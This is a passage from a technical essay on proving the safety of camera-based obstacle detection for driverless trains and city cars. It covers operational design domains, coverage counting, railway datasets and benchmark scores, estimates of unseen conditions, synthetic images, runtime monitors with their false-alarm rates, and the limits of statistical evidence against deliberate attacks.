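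Weiß, Zeller and colleagues (2024) describe in *Approach for Argumenting Safety on Basis of an Operational Design Domain* how that project defined and maintained its ODD. They regard a badly defined ODD as a major safety concern because the requirements, tests and safety case all depend on it. They therefore collect evidence that the definition is sufficiently complete and consistent. The project started from road standards and existing descriptions of the railway, drafted a first version for one use case, and took it to workshops with groups of experts. Representatives of those groups then reviewed each revision.

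The engineers separated the taxonomy, which lists the attributes that any rail ODD might need, from the description, which sets their values for one line. They wrote both in a machine-readable form, so a program could translate the labels on training images into ODD attributes and show where the two failed to overlap. Nobody can measure coverage without such labels. For example, an image can't count towards coverage of rain if no one recorded whether it was raining. The taxonomy became the starting point for DIN DKE SPEC 99004, a German specification on rail ODDs published in 2025.

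An ODD can be short when the task is narrow. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence (2026)*, which applies the German specification, gives the limits for a system that examines images of a single piece: image brightness, rotation of up to 30 degrees either way, and a shift of up to 5 mm. A vehicle's ODD needs many more attributes. The two ODDs below are invented and much shorter than real ones.

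| | Regional train, branch line from A to B | City car, one district |
|---|---|---|
| Scenery | Single track, six level crossings, no tunnels | Mapped streets and junctions, no freeways |
| Speed | Up to 160 km/h | Up to 50 km/h |
| Visibility | Above 2 km | Above 200 m |
| Rain and snow | Rain up to 7.6 mm per hour, no snowfall | Rain up to 7.6 mm per hour, no snowfall |
| Light | Day only, above 2,000 lux | Day, twilight, and night with street lighting |
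| Others in the way | People, animals, fallen trees, road vehicles at crossings | Pedestrians, cyclists, cars, trams, roadworks |
| Work beyond driving | Doors, contact with the dispatcher | None |

The list of scenery for the train is short enough that someone can check it by walking the line, while the list for the city car changes whenever a contractor puts up a fence. But the train has much stricter limits on light and visibility. If the light falls below 2,000 lux, as it can on a dark December afternoon, the operator has to put a driver on the train or cancel it.

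### Micro-ODDs

A single test result for a whole ODD can hide poor performance in rare conditions, because good results in common conditions outweigh it. In 2022 Philipp Schleiss and colleagues proposed splitting the ODD into micro-ODDs, small cells that each have their own requirement, data check and test result. Thomas and Conrad hope to use this idea to trace and test trained models. They would also write out the required behaviour for each cell, with sample images and the correct output, and then use methods for explaining models to find which parts of the network contribute to that behaviour. They suggest this as a direction for research and do not test it.

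The entries below, again invented, show how such a record could work for the regional train. The requirement in every cell is to miss at most 1% of people, and showing that it is met takes 300 independent encounters without a miss.

| Cell | Training data | Test result | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing adult, day, dry | 4,000 images from 60 places | No misses in 300 | Accept |
| Standing adult, day, rain | 900 images from 2 places | No misses in 300 | Find out where the tests took place; collect more data |
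| Crouching adult, day, dry | 3,000 images from 50 places | 9 misses in 300 | Retrain and test with new encounters |

The third cell alone has a miss rate of 3%. Pooling all three cells gives 9 misses in 900, or 1%, which could make the function appear to have just met its target.

*Incremental Validation of Automated Driving Functions using Generic Volumes (2025)* applies micro-ODDs to an automated shunting locomotive at the Munich North yard. It starts with two arrival tracks of similar complexity, 110 and 112, where vehicles move on sight without a train control system, and includes switches that the locomotive passes to the left and to the right. The plan is to build up the ODD from such cells because, according to the paper, the test cases for a wide, unspecific ODD are uncountable. A yard suits this approach because vehicles move slowly and the company can open two tracks before the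 rest. An operator has less freedom on a regional line, because it can't exclude crouching people if the cell for them fails. It can only improve the function, lower the speed or keep the driver.

Measuring coverage by cell also assumes that the function performs about equally well throughout each cell. If people in grey coats are hard to detect, "standing adult, day, dry" should be split into two cells, but the table doesn't show this. Smaller cells would help, but the number of cells to test grows quickly.

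### Counting combinations

Suppose an ODD has ten attributes with four values each. Weather might be clear, rain, fog or snow, and posture might be standing, walking, crouching or lying. That gives 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations. Testers staging one encounter every ten minutes, day and night, would need about 20 years to try each combination once.

Hunter and colleagues give this "state explosion" as one reason to prefer their domain model. As they describe it, an ODD specifies whether the system can run in rain, in the dark, and in both at once. The domain model lists running in rain and running in the dark as two requirements. This keeps the list short, but the combination goes untested unless somebody thinks to add it.

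Combinatorial testing is a compromise in which testers cover every pair of values, or every set of three, instead of every complete combination. Ten attributes with four values each form 45 pairs of attributes, and each of those has 4 × 4 = 16 pairs of values, so there are 45 × 16 = 720 value pairs to cover. For triples, the total is 120 × 64 = 7,680. Each scene has a value for every attribute, so it covers 45 value pairs and 120 triples at once.

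| What the tests must contain | Number of cells | Fewest scenes for one example of each | Fewest scenes for 300 examples of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every single value | 40 | 4 | 1,200 |
| Every pair | 720 | at least 16 | 4,800 |
| Every triple | 7,680 | at least 64 | 19,200 |
| Every complete combination | 1,048,576 | 1,048,576 | 315 million |

Coverage usually refers to the third column, but a single success in a cell is almost no evidence about the miss rate there. The last column supports a 1% claim in every cell, and for pairs it is still feasible in a large test programme. However, all 4,800 scenes must pass, and even a function with a true miss rate of 0.1% has less than a 1% chance of passing them all.

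In 2018, Chih-Hong Cheng and two colleagues turned this idea into a dataset measure called quantitative projection coverage. Projecting a dataset onto two attributes means ignoring all the others, so that each image falls into one of 16 boxes, such as "rain, dusk". Coverage is the share of boxes, over all pairs of attributes, that contain enough images. The measure also works with groups of three or more attributes. Engineers can set a different minimum for each box and rule out impossible combinations, such as snowfall at 30 °C. They can also use the measure to choose which scene to record next, by finding the one that would add an image to the most boxes still below their minimum.

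Pairwise coverage ensures that if one condition, or two together, always makes the function fail, at least one test will show it. This is very useful for conventional software, where Richard Kuhn and colleagues at NIST, the American standards institute, found that one or two conditions were enough to trigger most of the failures they studied. The same may not hold for a trained model, because light, contrast, distance and posture all affect the same few pixels.

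Even in a small example, tests can miss a failure that occurs only when three conditions combine. The following four tests cover two kinds of light, two kinds of weather and two kinds of clothing.

| Test | Light | Weather | Clothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Day | Dry | Bright |
| 2 | Day | Rain | Dark |
| 3 | Night | Dry | Dark |
| 4 | Night | Rain | Bright |

The four tests cover all twelve pairs of conditions, including night with rain, night with dark clothing, and rain with dark clothing, so pairwise coverage is 100%. But no test has a person in dark clothing on a rainy night, so a function that misses only those people would pass all four.

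In the larger example the gap is wider. Thirty scenes contain at most 30 × 120 = 3,600 triples, so they leave more than half of the 7,680 untested, even if they cover every pair. If all values were equally common, a single triple would occur in one encounter in 64, or 1.6%. A function that always failed in one untested triple would therefore exceed the 1% target even if it never failed anywhere else.

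### Weighting by exposure and severity

Values aren't equally common, and misses don't all do the same harm. Exposure is the share of encounters that fall into a cell. Suppose the company allows each cell to add at most 0.1 percentage points to the overall miss rate. The permitted miss rate in a cell is then 0.1% divided by its exposure. By the rule of three, the number of encounters needed without a miss is three divided by that rate. To include severity, the company can multiply the exposure by the number of people at risk. The exposures here are invented.

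| Cell | Exposure | People at risk | Misses allowed | Encounters needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing adult, day, dry | 60% | 1 | 0.17% | 1,800 |
| Adult, night, rain | 3% | 1 | 3.3% | 90 |
| Crouching child, dusk | 0.5% | 1 | 20% | 15 |
| Bus on a level crossing | 0.5% | 30 | 0.67% | 450 |

Weighting by exposure alone sets too weak a requirement in the row for the crouching child. Missing one child in five adds little to the total, so under this weighting that miss rate is acceptable and 15 tests are enough. A company that had to match a competent and careful driver in every situation could not accept that rate. A more sensible method is to set a ceiling for every cell, say 1%, and use the weights only to set stricter limits where exposure or severity is high.

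The exposures are also hard to obtain, because attributes depend on each other. If fog occurs in 2% of operating hours and dawn makes up 8%, multiplying gives 0.16% for fog at dawn. But if half of all fog occurs at dawn, the true figure is 1%, about six times as much. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains (2026)* builds such dependencies into the ODD. It uses a standard six-layer model for road driving and a simpler arrangement of areas around the clearance envelope for trains. In the train model, for example, the people and vehicles present can depend on the weather. Somebody still has to supply the probabilities, and although weather services have good figures for fog, hardly anyone has counted trespassers by hour and rainfall.

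### What public datasets contain

Companies keep most of their recordings private, so outsiders can judge coverage only from public data. Bätz, Klasek and colleagues (2026), in *Railway Artificial Intelligence Learning Benchmark (RAIL-BENCH)*, survey the available railway data and add their own collection. The two road datasets in the table date from around 2020, and larger ones have followed.

| Dataset | Size | Places | Dangerous situations |
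|---|---|---|---|
| OSDaR23 (rail) | 45 sequences, about 2.6 minutes | Stations, towns, suburban lines | Some staged |
| OSDaR26 (rail) | 77 sequences, about 29 minutes | The same, plus countryside | Some staged |
| RailGoerl24 (rail) | 12,205 images | One test site | All staged, with people and bicycles |
| RAIL-BENCH (rail) | 2,500 images for objects and rails | Stations, towns, suburbs, countryside | Some staged |
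| nuScenes (road) | 1,000 scenes, about 5.5 hours | Boston and Singapore | Ordinary traffic |
| Waymo Open Dataset (road) | 1,150 scenes, about 6.4 hours | Three areas in California and Arizona | Ordinary traffic |

OSDaR23 has camera, infrared, lidar and radar data, so it is valuable for testing channels against each other. But the train travels only about 426 m across all its sequences, roughly a third of the distance a regional train needs to brake from 160 km/h. OSDaR26 is much larger but still has less than a tenth of the recording time of either road dataset.

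The number of images is a poor guide to variety. One French set of railway signals has 105,352 images, but Bätz and colleagues put its effective size far lower because neighbouring frames look nearly the same. They left another set, with 22,302 images of people near tracks, out of their comparison because its labels are incomplete in all 135 scenes. New benchmarks can also reuse old images. *RailVQA* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark with 20,000 questions about single images. A large AI model generated the questions from 10,000 existing images, of which 8,500 came from RailSem19, an older dataset, and 1,500 from RailGoerl24. The questions may test a model's reasoning in a new way, but they add no new weather, places or people.

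A safety team would struggle to fill in a coverage table for weather and light from the published dataset descriptions. The survey by Bätz and colleagues sorts datasets by type of place and labelled objects, but not by rain, fog or time of day. They describe RAIL-BENCH as diverse in weather but give no counts, and its sequences for estimating the train's own motion were all recorded in daylight. Road data have gaps too, as nuScenes includes night and rain but not snow.

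Railway and city-car datasets differ most in how they capture people. A city car's cameras record pedestrians crossing in front of it throughout the day. A person in a train's path is a rare emergency, so researchers have to stage it with people who know where to stand. RAIL-BENCH contains 8,785 labelled people, with an average of 3.5 per image and up to 71 in one, but the crowds are at stations. A dataset can therefore contain thousands of people but only a few in the train's path, which are the examples needed for the safety case.

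### The RAIL-BENCH results

RAIL-BENCH comes from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology and the research centre attached to the German Federal Railway Authority. Its images are taken from the two OSDaR sets, unpublished recordings by the same teams, and YouTube videos filmed from drivers' cabs. The object task uses 1,500 images for training, 500 for tuning and 500 for testing. The images are split by location, so a model can't score well by memorising a place. The researchers withhold the correct answers for the test images and score submissions automatically.

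The score, average precision, runs from 0 to 100. It combines the share of reported boxes that are correct with the share of labelled objects that the model finds, over all confidence thresholds. In the figures below, a box is correct if its intersection over union with the label is at least 0.5. The figures are for DINO-DETR, the best of the three detectors tested, first after training on everyday photographs and then after further training on the railway images.

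| Object | General training | With railway images |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 54.5 | 71.2 |
| Road vehicle | 31.5 | 45.5 |
| Signal | 14.9 | 35.1 |
| Bicycle | 11.2 | 15.3 |

The improvement in detecting people is the most useful result for a safety case. A person looks the same beside a railway as beside a road, yet the model did much better after training on people in railway surroundings. Another detector, YOLO11L, improved from 45.4 to 58.7. A railway therefore can't simply use a carmaker's detector and cite its existing test results.

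The scores reflect false detections and badly placed boxes as well as missed people, so a score of 71.2 does not mean that the model overlooks 28.8% of people. They are calculated on single images, while the train has several seconds of them, and they give a passenger on the platform the same weight as someone between the rails. The researchers chose the images by hand to get as much variety as possible, with more from complex scenes. This improves coverage, but the images don't show conditions in the proportions that trains meet in service. The scores are also baselines for other researchers to beat, so they are weak evidence of what a manufacturer could achieve.

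Object size is a bigger problem for the regional train. Over all object types, DINO-DETR scores 39.6 on the easy level, which includes only objects of at least 2,500 pixels with little hidden, and 20.8 when all objects are included. With the camera assumed earlier, which has 2,000 pixels across 30 degrees, a standing adult covers 2,500 pixels at about 70 m. With 5,000 pixels across the same view, the distance is about 180 m. The easy level therefore covers only people who are too close for a train at 160 km/h to stop in time.

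A separate task tests whether models can find the rails, which is necessary for telling whether a person is in the train's path. Bätz and colleagues score this in two ways. The first cuts each rail into short pieces and checks their positions, with a tolerance tied to the width of the track because a pixel near the horizon covers a much longer distance than one near the train. The second checks whether the model has found whole rails. After additional training, the YOLinO model scored 59.2 for pieces but only 21.5 for whole rails. Finding whole rails matters at junctions, where the system must determine which pieces join to form the train's route.

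### Conditions missing from the list

All these measures start from a list of attributes, and full coverage of the list doesn't show whether the data covers attributes missing from it. This is the main objection to coverage as evidence, and RAIL-BENCH contains a measured example. In RailSem19, annotators mostly labelled plants growing between the rails as track. Under that rule, a dataset can contain any number of overgrown tracks without "vegetation on the track" being recorded as a condition.

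Bätz and colleagues trained a model called DeepLabV3+ on RailSem19's labels and tested it on images where annotators had marked low vegetation. Its intersection over union for low vegetation was 41.4 out of 100 across the whole image, but only 0.1 between the rails. When they trained the same model on their own labels instead, the score between the rails rose to 39.9. The comparison covers only 65 test images, but such a large difference is hard to attribute to chance. More RailSem19 images would not have helped, and a coverage report based on that dataset's categories would have shown no gap.

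The usual reply is that the list of operating conditions can be extended through reviews, hazard analysis and experience in service. *Fraunhofer's Artificial Intelligence*, a web page by the German research organisation that worked on the safe.trAIn ODD, recommends keeping separate views of which conditions are possible, which are expected and which the system currently supports, and looking for gaps between them. Comparing the views reveals a missing condition only if someone has already included it in at least one of them, so it can't find conditions that nobody has thought of.

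Hunter, McDermid and Burton (2024), in *Safety Analysis of Autonomous Railway Systems*, propose a seven-step method called SACRED, with a driverless light-rail system in Berlin as the motivating case. They worry that average performance can hide rare situations in which the function consistently performs badly. Their method begins with the domain model. Analysts then look for hazards in the environment it describes and in the records of earlier systems, and sort them into physical hazards, such as a branch on the track, and digital hazards, which concern how the computer represents the scene. In the third step, they check the result with people who know the work, for instance by interviewing drivers or reading incident reports. If they find a new source of hazards, they add it to the domain model and repeat the second and third steps. They continue until nothing new appears, then move on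 to responses to failures, a comparison with available technology, and a statement of the limits within which the system can run safely.

The loop is the valuable part because it lets analysts add to the list before any train runs. How much they add depends on whom they ask. The same research included interviews with British railway staff, but British drivers may not know what ends up on the tracks in Berlin. The Berlin system was also hypothetical, so the 2024 paper describes the steps but doesn't list any hazards found by following them. Nobody can yet say how many hazards an ordinary review would have missed.

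Field data can reveal conditions that nobody thought to list. During shadow running, engineers can check whether an existing cell describes the scene each time the function and the driver disagree. The frequency of scenes that fit no cell can also help them estimate how many conditions are still unseen. Each addition creates work, however. An eleventh attribute with four values raises the number of complete combinations from one million to more than four million. The number of pairs rises only from 720 to 880, but none of the existing recordings has a label for the new attribute, so someone has to add it before they count towards coverage again.

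## Rare and unlisted conditions: synthetic data and runtime monitoring

However often a company extends its list of conditions, its vehicles will still encounter some that aren't on the list. The company can't describe these conditions in advance, but it can estimate how often they will occur by counting the conditions its vehicles have encountered only once.

### Estimating how much is still unseen

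Suppose engineers pick 10,000 scenes independently from the recordings of a line and sort them into kinds, such as "deer on the track at dusk". If 40 kinds occur exactly once, the chance that the next scene is of a kind not yet in the collection is about

40 / 10,000 = 0.4%.

If 40 scenes in a collection of 10,000 are the only examples of their kind, the Good-Turing rule estimates that about 0.4% of new scenes will be of an unseen kind. The statistician I. J. Good published the rule in 1953, and *Just Wing It* (Pananjady, Muthukumar and Thangaraj, 2024) explains why it works. Each scene is removed in turn, as a stand-in for a new one, and compared with the other 9,999. Only the 40 single examples have no match, and they make up 0.4% of the collection.

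*Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts the estimate's worst-case mean squared error at about 0.62/*n*, which for 10,000 scenes means a typical error of 0.8 percentage points, twice the estimate itself. That worst case arises only when a large share of the scenes are the only ones of their kind, so √(*f*₁ + 2*f*₂)/*n* is a better guide to the typical error here, where *f*₁ and *f*₂ are the numbers of kinds that occur once and twice. If 20 kinds occur twice, the typical error is 0.09 percentage points, and the true figure probably lies between 0.2% and 0.6%.

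If every scene in the collection contains an obstacle, unseen kinds can add at most about 0.4 percentage points to the miss rate, even if the function misses all of them. A 1% target allows for that, but a 0.1% target doesn't unless the function detects most of the unseen kinds. A railway would struggle to build such a collection, because at one obstacle every 900 hours, a hundred trains running 20 hours a day would need 12 years to meet 10,000 obstacles. The railway would have to count ordinary scenes instead, and then the 0.4% describes unfamiliar track and weather but gives little information about unfamiliar obstacles.

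The result also depends on what counts as a kind. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, extend the rule to kinds with too few examples as well as none, and try it on recordings from body-worn motion sensors. Sorting one dataset by activity alone gave 14 kinds. Adding the tilt of the sensor gave 44, and adding the intensity of movement gave 78, with a larger share of thinly covered kinds each time. With still finer kinds, about 95% of the probability fell on those with fewer than five examples. The effect would be the same on a railway. If engineers used all the million combinations from the earlier ODD example, nearly every scene would be the only one of its kind and the estimate would approach 100%. It would fall towards zero if they put everyone on the track into a single kind called "person". The right kinds are those on which the function performs differently, and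 engineers know only some of them.

The independence assumption fails when engineers count consecutive video frames. Suppose 10,000 frames come from 200 scenes of 50 frames each, and 40 of those scenes are the only ones of their kind. Counted by frame, every kind occurs at least 50 times, so none occurs exactly once and the rule gives 0%. Counting by scene gives 40/200, or 20%. Pananjady and colleagues correct for this by leaving out each frame and a window of its neighbours, then checking whether that frame's kind occurs in the remaining frames. In this example, a window long enough to cover the whole scene restores the estimate to 20%. On a line in steady fog, the window might have to cover half an hour.

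The rule fails on a new route or in a new season, whatever window is used, because the next scene no longer comes from the same mixture of conditions as the collection. Ten thousand scenes recorded between May and September contain no snow, so the unseen share calculated from them, 0.4%, is far too low on the first snowy morning, when almost every scene is of an unseen kind. The company can repeat the count for each route and season, but it has no figure for winter until it has recorded scenes in winter. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) gives a mathematical limit: no estimator of the unseen share is reliable for every possible distribution. The safety case therefore always has to state an assumption about the sampling.

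### Making images of rare conditions

Synthetic data can help with conditions that are known but rarely recorded. The need is greater in rail, where cameras seldom capture people in a train's path or rails buried under mud or snow. In *Landscape of AI safety concerns* (2024), Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues, who worked on the safe.trAIn regional train, give railway accidents as their example of situations with too few real images. They list simulation, alteration of real images and generative AI as ways to fill the gap.

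Altering real images is the cheapest of these methods. For *Local and Global Information in Obstacle Detection on Railway Tracks*, Brucker, Cramariuc and colleagues (2023) made 7,142 test images by pasting objects from a public photo collection onto railway images. They smoothed the edges, corrected the brightness and added blur and noise so that the objects would blend in. They used these images to test a network that had never been trained on obstacles. The network had learned what small patches of track look like and treated anything else on the track as a possible obstacle, so it didn't depend on a list of obstacle types.

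This network did better than the other learned methods in the comparison, but every obstacle in the test was pasted into the image. A real branch casts a shadow on the ballast and may be half buried in it. The method would probably also mistake snow-covered rails for an obstacle, since they no longer look like track. It needs a map and the train's exact position to determine where the track should be in the image.

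### Whether errors on synthetic images match real ones

A synthetic image can look real to a person and still be a poor test. *Instance-Level Safety-Aware Fidelity of Synthetic Data and Its Calibration* (Cheng, Stöckel and Zhao, 2024) compares a synthetic image with a real one of the same scene at four levels: the pixels, the features that the network computes from them, the network's output, and only the part of the output that matters for safety. Agreement in pixels doesn't guarantee agreement in output, because a tiny change to an image can change what a network detects.

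Cheng and colleagues think synthetic and real images should be compared by the safety-relevant part of the model's output. A synthetic image is good enough if the model makes the same dangerous errors on it as on its real counterpart. In their example, a badly drawn pedestrian 200 m ahead of a slow car does no harm, since the car doesn't need to detect that person yet. A train at 160 km/h would already be too close to stop, so a generator good enough for city driving may not be good enough for rail.

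To test the idea, Cheng and colleagues took 90 photographs from KITTI, a road dataset, and used three generators to make a synthetic version of each. One generator imitated the look of a driving simulator. The other two redrew the scene with generative AI, one guided by the edges in the photograph and the other by its depth. The researchers then ran three object detectors on all the images and counted inconsistencies, meaning objects that a detector found in one version but missed in the other. They ignored small objects as too distant to matter. The table gives the counts after they chose the best contrast, brightness and sharpness for each combination.

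| Detector | Simulator style | AI guided by edges | AI guided by depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS | 105 | 216 | 230 |
| Faster R-CNN | 215 | 475 | 592 |
| SSD300 | 105 | 107 | 240 |

Even the lowest count is more than one inconsistency per pair of images. The choice of generator mattered much more than the settings. For FCOS with the simulator style, for instance, going from the worst settings to the best reduced the number of inconsistencies only from 123 to 105. The best settings also differed between detectors, so a company that changes its detector has to check the generator again. Cheng and colleagues chose the settings and counted the inconsistencies on the same 90 images, and they acknowledge that they only assume the results carry over to new scenes.

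The test was also easier than what a railway needs, because each synthetic image started from a real one. When Cheng and colleagues used DALL-E 3 to generate scenes from written descriptions, they couldn't control the number and position of vehicles precisely enough to match objects one by one, so they compared miss rates for nearby objects instead. This is a much weaker check, because a model that misses 10 of 100 real people and 10 of their 100 synthetic counterparts has the same miss rate on both, even if it misses entirely different people.

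Schnitzer and colleagues propose two tests for the network that finds the track in safe.trAIn. The first requires the network's average scores on real and synthetic images to differ by less than a threshold. The second requires the same of the patterns of activity inside the network. They added the second test because average scores depend heavily on which images the engineers choose. They give no value for either threshold and report no results, and safe.trAIn did not manage to resolve its concern about synthetic data.

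A matched comparison also shows how much synthetic tests can add to a safety case. Every real miss is either one that the synthetic version reproduces or one that it hides, so

real miss rate ≤ synthetic miss rate + share of cases with a miss only in the real version.

Tens of thousands of simulated tests can show that the function misses no more than 0.01% of synthetic obstacles. Hidden misses are cases where the function detects the synthetic obstacle but misses the matching real one. To show that these make up less than 1% of cases, engineers need about 300 matched pairs of synthetic and real encounters with no hidden miss. If the function detected the obstacle in all 300 real encounters, those alone would support the 1% claim. Synthetic tests therefore add little statistical strength in conditions that engineers can stage for real, though they are useful for finding failures. They are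 also useful for conditions that nobody can stage, but there the safety case has to assume that synthetic and real results still agree as they did where both were measured.

### What a runtime monitor can notice

Developers can generate synthetic images only of conditions they have thought of. For other conditions, the vehicle needs a runtime monitor, a component that checks during operation whether to trust the model's input or output. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) recommends monitoring the sensor data, the context, the flow of data, the model and its conclusions over both short and long periods. Both periods matter because images can change suddenly, as when a headlight fails, or over months, as when bushes grow beside the line.

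Out-of-distribution detection measures how much an image differs from the training data. In one common method, engineers store the numbers that the network computes internally for each training image. A monitor raises an alarm if the numbers for a new image are far from all the stored ones.

Recognizing unfamiliar images is quite different from recognizing when a detector has missed a person. Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, ran a common detector on everyday photographs and tested whether three methods for detecting unfamiliar images could pick out those in which it had missed somebody. The methods scored between 52.5% and 54.3%, where 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect. A detector can miss a person half hidden behind a parked van even when the street scene is familiar.

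Zimmermann and colleagues therefore trained a monitor on examples of misses. The monitor compares the detector's internal numbers with those of a large general-purpose image model and treats a mismatch as a warning. It scored 92.9% on the same scale. They then set the monitor so that it wrongly rejected 5% of the images in which the detector had found everyone. Among the images it accepted, the detector found 84.5% of the people, compared with 64.3% without the monitor.

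That is a large gain, but it was smaller in unfamiliar conditions, where a monitor matters most. In rain, snow and fog, the share of people found rose only from 66.1% to 71.4%. Across six groups of unusual images, which included sketches and tattoos as well as this weather, the average share rose from 29.1% to 34.2%. The paper's conclusion gives a figure of about 85% for unfamiliar images too, but its own results contradict this.

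A monitor can also check whether sensors agree, which requires no examples of misses. If the lidar measures a solid object where the camera model reports empty track, one of them is wrong. If both miss the object, the monitor raises no alarm, a limitation it shares with redundant channels. A train can also compare its camera images with its map. If a mast that should be visible at 1,500 m doesn't appear until 600 m, there is probably mist, even if the nearby ballast looks sharp. This check would detect the light mist that Gleirscher and colleagues' cameras might not recognise, but it wouldn't reveal a model's failure to detect people in grey coats.

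Engineers can also check consistency over time, since a person detected at 900 m shouldn't vanish at 850 m and reappear at 800 m. This check catches flickering detections but not a person the model has never detected. *TRIM* (2026) points out that a missed object may leave no candidate detection, and so no confidence score to check. Its monitor for lidar-based detectors instead tracks statistics of the detector's internal activity over time.

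### The false-alarm problem

At ten frames per second, a vehicle processes 36,000 frames an hour, so a monitor that raises one false alarm in 10,000 frames raises 3.6 an hour.

| False alarms per frame | False alarms in operation |
|---|---|
| 5% | 1,800 per hour |
| 1% | 360 per hour |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3.6 per hour |
| 1 in 360 million | 1 in 10,000 hours |

Researchers usually test monitors at false-positive rates near the top of this table. *EvoEye* (2026), which monitors Baidu's Apollo driving software in simulation, compares methods at rates of 1% and 5%. These rates are convenient for comparison, but if they applied to every frame, a vehicle could not brake at every alarm.

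The ratio of false to justified alarms is even worse. If a train meets an obstacle every 10,000 hours and the function misses 1% of obstacles, there is one dangerous miss every million hours. At 3.6 false alarms an hour, the monitor would raise 3.6 million false alarms for each justified one.

Waiting for two alarms in a row helps less than it might seem, because a shadow that triggers an alarm in one frame is usually still there in the next. If half of all false alarms continue into the next frame, the train still has 1.8 double alarms an hour, compared with one in about 2,800 hours if false alarms were independent.

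For this reason, counting separate events per hour of driving is more informative than counting frames. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) counts events this way for a monitor that predicts whether a car's planned path will bring it too close to another road user. The paper tests the monitor with four driving models on recorded city traffic.

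| False alarms allowed | Dangerous episodes detected |
|---|---|
| One every 2 minutes | 34–54% |
| One every 30 seconds | 71–84% |

The monitor still missed about half of the episodes at 30 false alarms an hour. Xiong and colleagues say a usable rate would be closer to one an hour, which they couldn't measure because the test recordings last only 50 minutes. The episodes were errors in plans that no car carried out, and they were very common, at one every 26 to 45 seconds. Between 11% and 21% of the predicted collisions involved an object that the driving model hadn't detected, and the monitor caught a smaller share of these than of the others at a fixed false-alarm rate.

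*Taming Silent Failures* (2025) reports much better figures. Its monitor caught 29 of 31 cases in which perception failed without warning, and raised no false alarms in 100 normal runs. With so few cases, the true detection rate could be from about 79% to 99%. The paper calculates that the false-alarm rate is at most 3.6% of runs, with 95% confidence, and calls this strong evidence. But if each run lasted one minute, a 3.6% rate would mean about two false alarms an hour.

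Some comparisons of monitors now treat lost availability as a drawback. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) rates monitors by how much safety they add and how often they take the perception component out of use, and warns that some would frequently hand control back to the driver. This would not work in a driverless vehicle, which has nobody to take over.

### A guarantee from calibration cases

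Conformal prediction uses a model's past errors to set a margin around its next output. Suppose engineers compare a camera's distance estimates with the true distance in 999 calibration cases, sort the errors by size, and find that the 990th smallest is 40 m. If the next case comes from the same conditions, its error is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the order, so it will be at most 40 m with a probability of at least 99%. This holds for any model, however opaque. Deshmukh and colleagues report that Lars Lindemann recommended the method at the Dagstuhl seminar for its simplicity and generality. But the 99% is an average over all cases. If crouching people make up 1% of cases, the margin could be too small for every one of them, and Pal and colleagues warn that errors may gather in such thinly covered conditions. Like the Good-Turing estimate, the guarantee also assumes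 that future cases resemble the calibration cases, so it no longer holds on a new route or in a new season. Lindemann's reading list includes versions for changed conditions, but these require engineers to know something about how the conditions have changed. A margin around a distance estimate also doesn't help if the model fails to detect the person.

### What the vehicle does after an alarm

After a monitor raises an alarm, the vehicle needs a fallback, such as stopping. A city car can stop quickly, but it may then block a junction, obstruct a train on a level crossing, or be hit by other drivers on a fast road. Pulling over is often better, but the car needs perception to find a free space, and the alarm means its perception may be faulty. It therefore needs a second perception channel that doesn't share the fault and is good enough to guide it to the kerb.

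A train needs no free space to stop in, but it needs a long distance to stop. It may halt in a tunnel or on a bridge, where rescuers have trouble reaching it, and impatient passengers may climb down onto the track. In a tunnel, driving on slowly to the next station is probably safer than stopping, since people and animals are less likely to be on the track there.

Slowing down is the more natural fallback for a train when the monitor flags only long-range detection as unreliable. With 300 m of reliable sight, the regional train has to slow from 160 km/h to the 66 km/h calculated earlier. That takes half a minute and about a kilometre, during which the train is going too fast to stop within the distance it can reliably see. A monitor that recognises fog only once the train is in it therefore can't prevent this part of the risk. Weather stations along the line, or a warning from the train ahead,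 could alert the train early enough to slow down before it reaches the fog.

A mild response also makes false alarms more tolerable. If a train reacts to the first alarm by braking at 0.3 m/s² for five seconds, it slows by about 5 km/h, which few passengers will notice. It brakes harder only if the alarm persists. However, the train travels about 200 m in those five seconds, and that distance is no longer available for stopping.

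Some experimental evidence suggests that a simple fallback can work for cars. Xiong and colleagues connected their monitor to a simulated car's brakes, so that the car stopped whenever the predicted risk was high. The collision rate of one driving model fell from 63.9% to 23.7%. The scenarios were all designed to be dangerous, so the result doesn't show how the car would behave in ordinary traffic.

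Mauricio Castillo-Effen of Lockheed argued at Dagstuhl that developers can't foresee all conditions. He said they should start with a narrow domain and widen it gradually, with runtime monitoring as protection. This would suit a railway, which can open one line in summer and add winter later. The approach works only if the monitor is good at recognising conditions the company has not yet added.

The credit the monitor deserves in the safety case depends on that ability. Suppose 0.4% of encounters are of an unseen kind and the function misses half of them, which adds 0.2 points to the miss rate. Zimmermann and colleagues' monitor cut the miss rate in the images it accepted by 57% on ordinary photographs. If it did the same here, and the fallback always worked in time, at most 0.09 points would remain, just inside a 0.1% target. In rain, snow and fog it cut the miss rate by only 16%, which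 would leave up to 0.17 points. For conditions nobody has listed, it is more honest to use the 16% figure, though even that is a guess.

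## Including deliberate attacks in the safety argument

Mist, crouching children and unlisted conditions occur by chance, so engineers can at least estimate how often they occur. If a function misses 1% of obstacles, however, an attacker who finds one of the situations behind those misses can recreate it at will, and the function will then miss nearly every obstacle the attacker hides. Three hundred test encounters without a miss don't show that the function can withstand such an attack, because the testers took them from ordinary conditions.

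Hourly rates have the same problem. A fleet of 100 trains, each running 20 hours a day, accumulates 730,000 hours a year. A target of 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour therefore allows the fleet one failure in about 14 years, and one successful attack would use up that allowance. To include attacks in the rate, the company would have to know how likely somebody is to attempt one in the next 14 years. It can't work that out from accident records, because the likelihood depends on people's motives and on the techniques others publish.

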